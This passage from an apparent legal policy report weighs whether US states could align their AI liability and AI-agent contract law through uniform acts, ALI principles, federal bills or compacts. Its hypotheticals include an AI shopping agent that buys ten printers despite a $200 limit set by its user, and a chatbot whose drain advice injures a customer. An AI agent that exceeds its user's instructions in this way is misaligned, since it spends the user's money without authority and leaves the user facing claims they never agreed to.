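A uniform rule on AI would also have to fit with each state's other injury rules. Suppose the customer lost $100,000 but had ignored a warning on one of the bottles. The table shows what the customer could recover for negligence if a jury found the customer 40 or 60 percent at fault.

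| State and rule | Customer 40% at fault | Customer 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| California: damages fall by the customer's share of fault | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Ohio: the same, but a customer who is more than half at fault gets nothing | $60,000 | $0 |
| Maryland: a customer with any share of the fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 |

Identical statutes defining a developer's duty of care would leave all these differences in place. To remove them, the legislatures would have to change the fault rules that also govern car crashes and falls in shops, or create a separate fault rule for AI.

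The ULC has already tried to make this part of the law uniform. Its Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977 would have reduced damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, as California does. Washington and Iowa based statutes on it, but Iowa barred claims by people who were mostly at fault, and the act did not spread widely. The ULC's 2002 act on dividing responsibility among several wrongdoers did not spread widely either. In 1979, the US Department of Commerce published a model product liability act for the states. Some legislatures borrowed from it, but Mazzarella and Metzger note that the states' laws still differ considerably.

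These acts are only a few cases, and each had its own problems. The ULC did better with a narrower act on *contribution*, which lets a defendant who has paid an entire judgment recover part of it from others who were also responsible. A good number of states enacted versions of that act, perhaps because it mostly dealt with how defendants divided the payment and did not decide whether the injured person would be paid.

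Both sides of the AI dispute are already organized. In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states filed separately but with the same outside counsel. Private plaintiffs' lawyers have their own coordinated cases in California. The developers, NetChoice and potentially any business that deploys a chatbot are on the other side. Anyone drafting an AI liability act would face these groups from the first meeting, whereas the customers who opposed UCITA took years to form a coalition.

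Ross Barnes, the founder of an AI consulting firm, told Newsweek that uniformity may come without a common statute. If one state treats chatbots as products, Barnes expects others to follow and companies to build to the strictest standard instead of running 50 versions. This is plausible for disclosure and design requirements, but no design can satisfy a rule that makes a company liable even when it has taken all reasonable care. Even if the company makes its chatbot safer, buys insurance or stops offering it in that state, its liability for the same injury will still depend on where the injured person sues.

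### The ALI's project on AI liability

Courts have done more than legislatures to make injury law uniform across states. In 1965, the American Law Institute published section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a rule holding sellers strictly liable for physical harm from unreasonably dangerous products. The section had no legal force of its own, but judges could adopt it when a case required it. Within about two decades, most states had accepted strict product liability in some form, usually through court decisions.

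The ALI is preparing *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporter is Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. As it did for software contracts, the ALI chose to write principles instead of a restatement. On June 26, 2026, the project's advisers and a group of interested ALI members, who had already received earlier drafts, met online to discuss another.

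The ALI's principles could help a judge in the drain case decide whether the advice was a design defect, or how to divide the loss between the developer and the retailer. But if New Jersey enacted A5607, its courts would have to apply strict liability whatever the ALI recommended, while an Ohio court with no such statute could follow the ALI. If more legislatures act before the principles are ready, fewer courts will be free to use them.

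Section 402A is also an encouraging example, but its success may not be repeated. It gave courts one fairly simple rule when many judges already wanted to move in that direction. Judges have not yet agreed on whether a chatbot is a product, and the software contract principles of 2009 seem to have had only modest influence.

### Federal proposals

Technology companies would rather have one federal standard than wait for courts and legislatures to converge. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in a report described by StateScoop that inconsistent state definitions make compliance harder and divert attention from safeguards for children. In its 2025 budget bill, Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 after many states objected.

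In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. It criticized Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, so the administration also planned to recommend a federal law that would. It planned to exempt child safety laws, and MultiState reports that it later asked Congress not to preempt state rules protecting children from harmful chatbots.

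Two House members, one from each party, released a draft AI bill in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

That phrase would probably cover much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which tell developers how to manage risk. Its effect on liability is less clear. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers. New Jersey's bill singles out chatbots, but it makes companies liable for injuries from their use and does not tell developers how to build them. A developer would argue that liability for every injury changes how it builds a model. Courts might need most of the three years to settle this.

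Some Democrats want federal law to expand private liability. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would also apply to deployers that substantially alter or misuse an AI system (UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*). Under that rule, the Ohio retailer's liability could depend on whether it had merely installed the chatbot or changed how it worked.

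Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This improves the prospects of the October proposals and makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely. But a liability bill would still need President Trump's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. A similar effort failed in 1996, when President Clinton vetoed a bill to standardize parts of product liability law and limit punitive damages. A narrower law on children's use of chatbots looks more achievable, because both parties have supported such laws in the states and the administration has accepted that states may make them.

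## Features that would help or hurt a uniform AI act

### The ULC's work on AI

In September 2023, the ULC formed a committee to study how state governments use AI. The ULC has kept to this less contentious subject while legislators argue over who should pay when AI injures someone. The committee's charge, as reproduced by CDIA, the credit-reporting industry's trade association, covers buying AI tools, auditing them, avoiding bias and letting people appeal.

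The committee found that state proposals differed widely. The Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI*, an April 2024 memo, describes a New York bill that would bar agencies from buying AI unless a law specifically authorized it, and an Arizona law that funded chatbots for communicating with the police. Either approach has little effect on neighboring states, so uniformity here would mostly help companies that sell to several governments.

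Study committees normally finish within a year, but this one was still on the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* list in spring 2026. No committee on the list dealt with private AI contracts or AI liability. The nearest subjects were children's safety online, data about brain activity, and subscriptions for features already built into a car. The ULC does not appear to have announced an AI committee since then, and none of the four acts it approved in July 2026 concerns AI. According to Stradley, they cover trusts and estates, the removal and adoption of American Indian children, occupational licences for military families, and property that adults hold for children.

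The Uniform Law Commission's (ULC) criteria make it easier to get a study than a draft. A study committee costs little because it does not meet in person, and the ULC tells its screeners that doubts about uniformity in an emerging field should not by themselves rule out a study. The committee's report must include the main counterarguments and any dissents. To go on to drafting, an AI proposal would have to meet the ULC's usual tests, including likely adoption and the risk of preemption, and compete with other projects for time at the annual meetings. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Uniform Law Commission* (2021) notes that the ULC generally tries to avoid politically controversial subjects. A proposal on AI contracts might avoid that objection, but it would be much harder for one on AI liability to do so because eight attorneys general are already suing OpenAI.

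### Eight questions for a draft

The record of UCITA and other uniform acts suggests eight questions that a study committee could ask about any AI proposal:

1. Do differences between states cost people much? They did for lenders before revised Article 9, but publishers managed without UCITA because courts enforced most of their licences.
2. Who would lose, and could they block it? UCITA threatened to cost insurers and other business customers money, and one reluctant committee could kill a bill.
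3. Can a standard form remove the act's protections? Most of UCITA's rules were defaults that the next licence could replace.
4. Does the act leave consumer law intact? UCITA's supporters said it did, but the ULC later warned legislators that their older statutes might not cover software.
5. Is it narrow? UETA has 21 sections and mostly left alone the question of who owes what to whom.
6. Will the ALI and the ABA support it? An act can succeed without the ALI, but both bodies' objections to UCITA gave legislators a reason to refuse it.
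7. Will it outlast the technology? In July 2025, the Uniform Law Commission began updating the Trade Secrets Act, which it had last amended 40 years earlier.
8. Does federal law reward states for enacting it? E-SIGN did this for UETA.

The second question deserves the most weight, and opponents can stall or alter a bill without being as rich as the insurers were. Stradley reports that a police union and some prosecutors oppose Pennsylvania's bill on recording interrogations, which is unlikely to pass soon. A consumer debt bill there will probably need changes to satisfy a single legal aid organization, and those changes would make it less uniform.

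The table applies the questions to three possible acts. The first would add a short rule on AI agents to UETA, the second would give large developers common definitions and incident-report forms, and the third would divide losses among developers, deployers and users.

| Question | AI agents | Definitions and forms | Dividing losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of state differences | Low now, but could grow | Low, and only for a few developers | High, because strangers' claims have no choice-of-law clause |
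| Likely losers | Retailers, users or AI companies, depending on the rule | Hardly anyone | Developers, deployers or injured people, most of them organized |
| Could a form remove it? | Yes, unless the act prevents this | No | Yes, unless the act prevents this |
| Effect on consumer law | None, if the act says so | None | Would change users' rights to compensation |
| Narrow? | Yes | Yes | No |
| ALI and ABA | ABA support would help | Not very important | The ALI is writing its own principles |
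| Durable? | Probably, if it avoids technical definitions | Only with regular updates | Partly |
| Federal reward | None, and changing UETA carries a risk | None, and Congress may take over | None |

### A short rule on AI agents

A uniform act could include a short, useful rule that an AI agent's action binds its user unless the other party knew, or had reason to know, that the action went beyond the user's instructions. Under this rule, a seller would have reason to know of any limit that the agent sent it in a standard format.

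Under this rule, the user whose agent ordered ten printers would owe nothing if the agent had sent the retailer the $200 limit. If it had sent no limit, the user would probably owe $1,800. The retailer could therefore tell from its own records whether it had a sale. The user's liability would depend on whether the AI company had built the agent to send limits, and the company's terms might disclaim responsibility for not doing so.

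The rule would also have to prevent an agent from waiving its user's protection against the agent's unauthorized acts. Otherwise, a retailer's standard terms could state that the buyer accepts everything its agent does, and an agent that had exceeded its instructions could waive the protection by ticking the box. A waiver that the user had read and accepted personally would be different, at least in a business deal.

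The drafters could start from the optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, which contains a similar test. The UN Information Service (2024) describes the model law as a supplement to existing laws on electronic transactions. The ULC has borrowed from UNCITRAL before. Gabriel (2000) writes that its drafters meant to pattern UETA on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

Amending UETA itself would be risky, however. The easier of E-SIGN's two tests protects a state's version of UETA from preemption only if it follows the text the ULC approved in 1999. A state that added a section on AI agents would invite lawsuits over whether its version still qualified. The ULC could avoid most of this risk by putting the rule in a separate act. E-SIGN recognizes a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's act is legally attributable to the person it would bind, and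 it leaves attribution to other law. A separate rule on attribution would therefore probably not conflict with E-SIGN.

Some specialists doubt that the states need any new rule. Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that UETA and E-SIGN can easily address many of the problems that AI agents raise. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* and the Future of Privacy Forum also point to UETA. But UETA does not settle who pays when an agent orders too much, as with the nine extra printers.

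The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) predicts that businesses will build legal uncertainty into their prices and product design if regulators wait. It also recommends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau clarify that people who authorize an agent keep at least some of their federal rights to dispute certain payment errors with their banks. No state act could fix this part of the problem, so even with a good state rule on authority, the printer buyer might still have to argue with a bank that considered the payment authorized.

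This is still the best of the three candidates. It is short, it concerns contracts, and the groups it affects do not yet seem to have fixed positions. Its main weakness is that the states do not yet disagree about authority, so legislators have no conflict to resolve and can reasonably wait for the courts. In the meantime, the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) could revise UETA's official comments. According to the ULC, the joint project on check and wire fraud that it set up with the ALI in February 2026 may produce new UCC text, new comments or only a commentary. New comments do not need legislative approval, but they could not create a rule on authority, because UETA's text leaves that subject to other law.

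### Common definitions and incident reports

The states with laws on frontier developers have already aligned much of their law without a uniform act. California and New York began with different definitions, duties and penalties. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that New York legislators introduced an amendment in January 2026 to bring their act into line with California's, and that it became law in March. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says that the California, New York and Illinois laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, and look intentionally coordinated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as taking the same approach.

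The remaining issues are mostly paperwork. *State AI Safety Laws*, by the accounting firm KPMG, shows that each state assigned reporting to a different kind of agency. Developers in California report to the Office of Emergency Services, New York is creating an office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois chose its emergency management agency. The agencies could agree on one reporting form without legislative approval.

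The definitions could still diverge again. New York's new office is responsible for updating them as technology and international standards develop, but California does not have to adopt the changes. If New York changed its definition of a critical safety incident in 2028, a developer might have to report an event there that it would not have to report in California. A shared procedure for updating the definitions would therefore be more useful than identical initial definitions.

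An act on this subject would attract few opponents, since developers would rather fill in one form than three. But the benefit is too small to justify several years of the ULC's time. The act's greatest weakness is that it would reach legislatures after other texts had begun to spread, as the ULC's Personal Data Protection Act did. Congress might also displace it. Dunne describes the draft House bill of June 2026 as an attempt to turn the three states' regime into federal law. A common form that the agencies maintain together would provide most of the benefit, and later states could adopt it by reference.

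### Dividing the loss

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, shows what a loss-sharing act might contain. It treats frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm. Unlike New Jersey's chatbot bill, it requires a defect for liability. It lists factors for courts to consider, including testing, safeguards against misuse and whether a person could realistically have stopped the system.

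Suppose the Ohio customer whom the drain chatbot injured lost $100,000, and the court finds the developer 80 percent responsible and the retailer 20 percent. Under the bill, liability is *joint and several*, so the case could go as follows:

1. The customer collects the full $100,000 from the retailer.
2. The retailer sues the developer for contribution and recovers $80,000.
3. The developer points to a contract in which the retailer promised to reimburse it for all claims. The bill makes that promise void.

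The retailer ends up paying $20,000. Without the third rule, it could have had to pay everything for a system it had no means of inspecting. If the developer were bankrupt, the retailer would still have to pay everything, because joint and several liability puts the risk of a defendant's bankruptcy on the other defendants rather than the injured person.

The bill's wording is open to dispute even on this point. Each company is jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its acts were a proximate cause of the harm. A retailer's lawyer would argue that this phrase limits the retailer's liability to its own 20 percent share, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability.

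Legislators also disagree about how to divide liability between developers and deployers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. Nebraska's chatbot law for minors takes the opposite approach. In *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, Deo (2026) praises the law because model developers are not liable for violations by companies that build on their models, which in Deo's view puts responsibility on whoever controls the product. Both positions have merit, because the retailer controls where the chatbot appears and what customers may ask it, while only the developer can change how the model responds to a question about chemicals.

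The bill would also leave in place each state's rules on how much a careless customer can recover and its product liability doctrines for judging defects. Even if all 50 states enacted the same text, their courts would still reach different results.

The bill's most serious flaw repeats a problem from UCITA. The bill applies if the harm happened in the state or if the developer, distributor or deployer regularly does business there. Read literally, Ohio's version could cover a Kentucky resident's injury in Kentucky. If Kentucky had a different version, both would apply to the same injury. The bill also voids contract terms that choose another state's law or courts. States that opposed UCITA passed bomb-shelter laws to protect their own residents, but this bill would also reach other states' cases. Courts would probably narrow its reach, but only after lawsuits.

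The ULC should not try to draft a full loss-sharing act now. Its main weakness would be that nearly every possible rule would hurt some organized group, and in most states at least one of those groups would have allies on the relevant committee. A smaller act could cover only contribution between developers and deployers, and leave the injured person's claim to existing law. States adopted the ULC's earlier act on contribution more widely than its acts on fault. The drafters would still have to decide whether a developer's standard contract could override the act's division of liability. Allowing the override would mean the act changed very little for small retailers, but developers would oppose an act that prohibited it.

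### Four years against two months

The ULC usually needs two annual meetings to finish a text. The Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025) lists the drafts that commissioners debated in July 2025. Commissioners approved four of them a year later. Two others, on child entertainers online and on disclosures in commercial financing, were debated again in 2026 and are still unfinished.

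If the ULC authorized a study of AI agents in January 2027, the study took a year, and drafting began immediately afterward, commissioners could read the text in July 2028 and approve it in July 2029. States adopted UETA quickly. By Gabriel's count, 23 had enacted it by December 2000, 17 months after its approval. At that rate, 23 states would have enacted the new act by December 2030. If the ULC took its more usual four years or longer before approval, the act would reach 23 states at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

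State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Dunne. If they continued at that pace, they would enact about 600 more before the faster version of the uniform act reached 23 states. Counts for 2026 are higher but inconsistent, presumably because trackers define AI bills differently. Deo reports more than 1,300 bills in the first half of the year, while FREOPP, a free-market think tank, reports 1,561 by March.

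Most of those laws concern subjects such as elections, health care and chatbots for children, so they would not conflict with a rule on AI agents' authority. The delay therefore matters less for that rule than for the other two candidates. New York took only about two months to pass the amendment that matched its frontier law to California's, and no uniform act can match that speed.

### Other ways to align state law

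States move quickly when they copy one another, but they copy whichever text suits them. Deo, who writes for a site run by a technology trade association, offers Nebraska's law as a model. The law covers listed features of chatbots that minors use, such as sexual content and claims to be human. It exempts narrow customer service bots, allows only the attorney general to sue, and gives companies until July 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute's bill would allow injured people to sue and would void their waivers. If half the states copied one text and half copied the other, companies would face two fairly consistent bodies of law instead of 50, but that would not settle who pays for injuries.

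Legislators can also write model acts themselves. At the National Council of Insurance Legislators, sponsors from New York and Oklahoma began discussing a model act on insurers' use of AI (NCOIL, 2025). In 2026, the council adopted a resolution supporting state regulation of AI in insurance (NCOIL, 2026). Its members can vote for a bill in their own legislatures, which most uniform law commissioners cannot. They also have some protection under federal law, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally leaves insurance regulation to the states. An act for one regulated industry may therefore be easier to achieve than one for every business that uses AI, though it would not help with problems outside that industry.

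An *interstate compact* is a contract between states. Each legislature enacts the same text, and no state can change it alone, so a compact prevents variations like those Virginia and Maryland introduced into UCITA. States already use one to let insurers file certain products, such as life insurance, with a joint commission instead of with every state. A similar body could receive AI incident reports and keep the definitions current. But a legislature gives up more control by joining a compact than by passing a uniform act, and some compacts need the consent of Congress. A compact is therefore a poor fit for liability, where states disagree about what the rules should be.

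For liability, the ALI's principles look more promising than any of these, if courts are willing to use them. Mark Geistfeld, the project's reporter, said in a May interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), that the whole project would take "easily a decade". The ALI approved it in October 2024, so it might not be complete until the mid-2030s. But courts can cite preliminary drafts long before then, and Geistfeld is choosing the order of topics with this in mind.

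Geistfeld also said the drafters reason that courts have treated tangible things as products because the maker's safety decisions are fixed in the thing itself, so a court can judge it separately from the maker's conduct. A judge could ask whether the same is true of a chatbot without waiting for the ALI's members to vote. The project has about 60 advisers, including the general counsel of leading AI companies. It grew partly out of a meeting where people from the industry said they would welcome a clearer account of their existing duties. Involving the industry early may reduce later opposition, but it also gives developers' lawyers a voice in rules that will affect injured people. Geistfeld acknowledged that a one-sided text would have less influence.

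Private rules for AI agents may arrive before a uniform act. In *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the American Arbitration Association, whose leaders doubt that existing law is ready, describes its project to help companies settle legal terms and dispute procedures before conflicts become widespread. Companies could adopt such terms in months, but shoppers would have no vote on them.

Congress could impose one rule on every state at once, and only Congress could also settle the payment and arbitration questions. It could instead reward states for enacting a common text, as it did in E-SIGN. That would require a text both parties could accept, and no such text exists for liability.

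### Whether the states should agree at all

The argument for letting states differ is strongest when nobody knows which rule is best. Nebraska and New Jersey legislators have proposed nearly opposite rules on who should be liable for what a chatbot does. If both became law, a few years of data on injuries, insurance premiums and the number of companies still offering chatbots in each state might show which approach works better. A single national rule would prevent this comparison, and correcting a bad one would require 50 legislatures to act.

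States are also trying approaches that no drafting committee would propose for every state. *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, describes a plan for a new kind of company in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs under close regulatory supervision. If the plan fails, other states will have lost little. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and that mandatory transparency is a better starting point. The same reasoning counts against fixing the details of liability in a uniform act.

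FREOPP objects that each new state law brings its own definitions and penalties, and that most of the bills will make AI harder to build without making anyone safer. The number of bills is weak evidence for this, because most fail and a given company can ignore many of those that pass. The cost of learning the rest falls hardest on small deployers. A large developer can pay lawyers to follow 50 legislatures, but a hardware retailer with customers in six states probably can't.

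One better reply to the case for variety is that states can learn from one another only if they measure the same things. If California and New York count different events as incidents, nobody can tell whose developers are safer, so common definitions would make experiments with other rules more informative. Another is that an experiment should mostly affect the people whose legislature chose it. States passed bomb-shelter laws against UCITA because Virginia's rules could apply to an Iowa machine shop, and the Future of Life Institute's bill could similarly apply to injuries in other states.

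A uniform act could deal with that second problem without making liability the same everywhere, by specifying only which state's law governs an AI injury, for example the law of the state where the person was hurt. If the Kentucky neighbor breathed the gas in Ohio, Ohio law would apply in any enacting state where the neighbor sued. The ULC has just finished an act of this kind for trusts and estates. Plaintiffs' lawyers might oppose one for AI because they like to choose a favorable court, and developers might oppose it if they expected the injured person's state to be strict. But neither group would be fighting over how much a developer owes, which each state could still decide for itself.
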